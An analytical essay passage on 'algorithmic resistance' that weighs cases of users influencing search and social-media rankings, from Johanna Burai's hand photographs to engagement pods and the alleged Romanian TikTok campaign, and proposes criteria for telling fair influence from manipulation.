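In 2015 a Swedish design student, Johanna Burai, searched Google Images for a picture of a hand and found only white hands and pictograms. She photographed six non-white hands, put the pictures on a website and sent out a press release. Specialists in search optimisation had told her that changing Google's results was nearly impossible, but that links and copies on highly ranked websites would help. The magazine Dazed, BuzzFeed and Swedish public broadcasters covered the project, and within months several of her pictures were among the top results for "hand".

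Velkova and Kaun (2019), in *Algorithmic resistance*, call Burai's approach "repair politics". She used Google's own logic to correct a biased result, without changing its code. They call such resistance "complicit" because it accepts the system's terms. The evidence that she succeeded is fairly good even without a comparison group, since the pictures were new and could hardly have reached the top on their own. However, the evidence covers only one search, and her success depended on journalists. Equally good photographs that no large outlet covered would probably have stayed invisible.

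Velkova and Kaun admit that the same methods could strengthen existing biases or amplify extremism. Their own examples show how hard it is to separate acceptable uses from harmful ones by technique. In one, activists attached an alternative meaning to an American politician's name in Google's results for more than a decade. The activists may have considered this a kind of protest, but the politician probably did not.

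Bonini and Treré think the disagreement comes from the moral position of whoever is judging. "Optimisation" and "gaming" are both deliberate attempts to influence a technical system, and Bonini and Treré argue that the main difference is that the platform permits one and forbids the other. They borrow the idea of a "moral economy" from E. P. Thompson, a historian who studied the food riots of eighteenth-century England. Rioters who forced merchants to sell grain at the customary price believed they were defending a right, though no such right existed in the market economy. On this account, platforms regard competition between individuals as fair, and some users think helping one another is fair too. Platforms have far more power to enforce their definition of fairness. Caitlin Petre and colleagues call this "platform paternalism".

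Bonini and Treré's framework explains well why Instagram and the members of a pod describe the same likes so differently, but it is less useful for deciding who is right. They also apply it to click fraud and political bots, and they accept that users' actions can be reprehensible or criminal. Because the framework covers both book clubs and bot networks, distinguishing between them requires some other standard.

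Zenkl (2024), in *Exploring Algorithmic Resistance and Breaching*, considers what counts as "resistance". The political scientist James Scott required resisters to act with political intent, but Zenkl prefers a broader notion that includes people who don't think of themselves as resisting anything. He holds that no final definition is possible. Some scholars he cites limit the term to responses "from below". That would seem to exclude a businessman who allegedly spent millions supporting an outsider candidate, though the candidate's supporters could say he was fighting established parties and a giant company. Organised users may not clearly count as "below" either. Zenkl cites a study in which 61% of Norwegians had little or no awareness of algorithms, so users able to organise against a ranking are already better informed than most of the people it affects.

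In 2014, Gillespie raised a more basic doubt about whether people who adapt to a system that decides who is seen are gaming it at all.

Motives are hard to establish, and everyone claims to have good ones. It seems more useful to ask what other users could see, whether the reactions came from paid or automated accounts, and who paid for the result.

| Case | How open it was | Paid or automated accounts | Who bears the cost |
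|---|---|---|---|
| Tulsa | Public on TikTok, deceptive towards the rally's organisers | None reported | The organisers, and protesters who gave them personal data |
| Black authors on BookTok | Public | Mostly unpaid, though publishers send books to popular reviewers | Promoters who may grow more slowly |
| Fans and streaming charts | Known to fans, not visible in the chart position | Real listeners, many repeated plays | Fans' time, and artists without organised fans |
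| Romania, as alleged | Hidden | Both | Rival candidates and voters |
| Coded wording | Hidden from filters, readable by those who know the code | None needed | People who search for the ordinary word, and moderators |
| Burai's photographs | Public, with a press release | None reported | Hardly anyone |

The Tulsa protesters deceived the campaign but not TikTok's viewers, who knew what they were being asked to do and could decline. One user withdrew their call to register because they thought that registering would flatter the president and give his campaign the protesters' data. In Romania, if the allegations are right, viewers could not make an informed choice, because they did not know that some comments came from a coordinated network or that a creator's enthusiasm was paid for.

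"Manipulation" fits best where a campaign gives viewers a false idea of who is reacting, or why. Pods are hard to classify under this rule, since their members are real people who comment on posts because it's their turn. In Fedorova and colleagues' model, the people who boost niche posts they don't care for are no more sincere, yet when they succeed, the niche's fans gain and nobody loses. So insincerity alone doesn't make a campaign objectionable, and the size and distribution of the harm also matter. A pod takes a few places in a feed from other posts, whereas the annulment in Romania cancelled the vote of everyone who took part in the first round, including people who had never opened TikTok.
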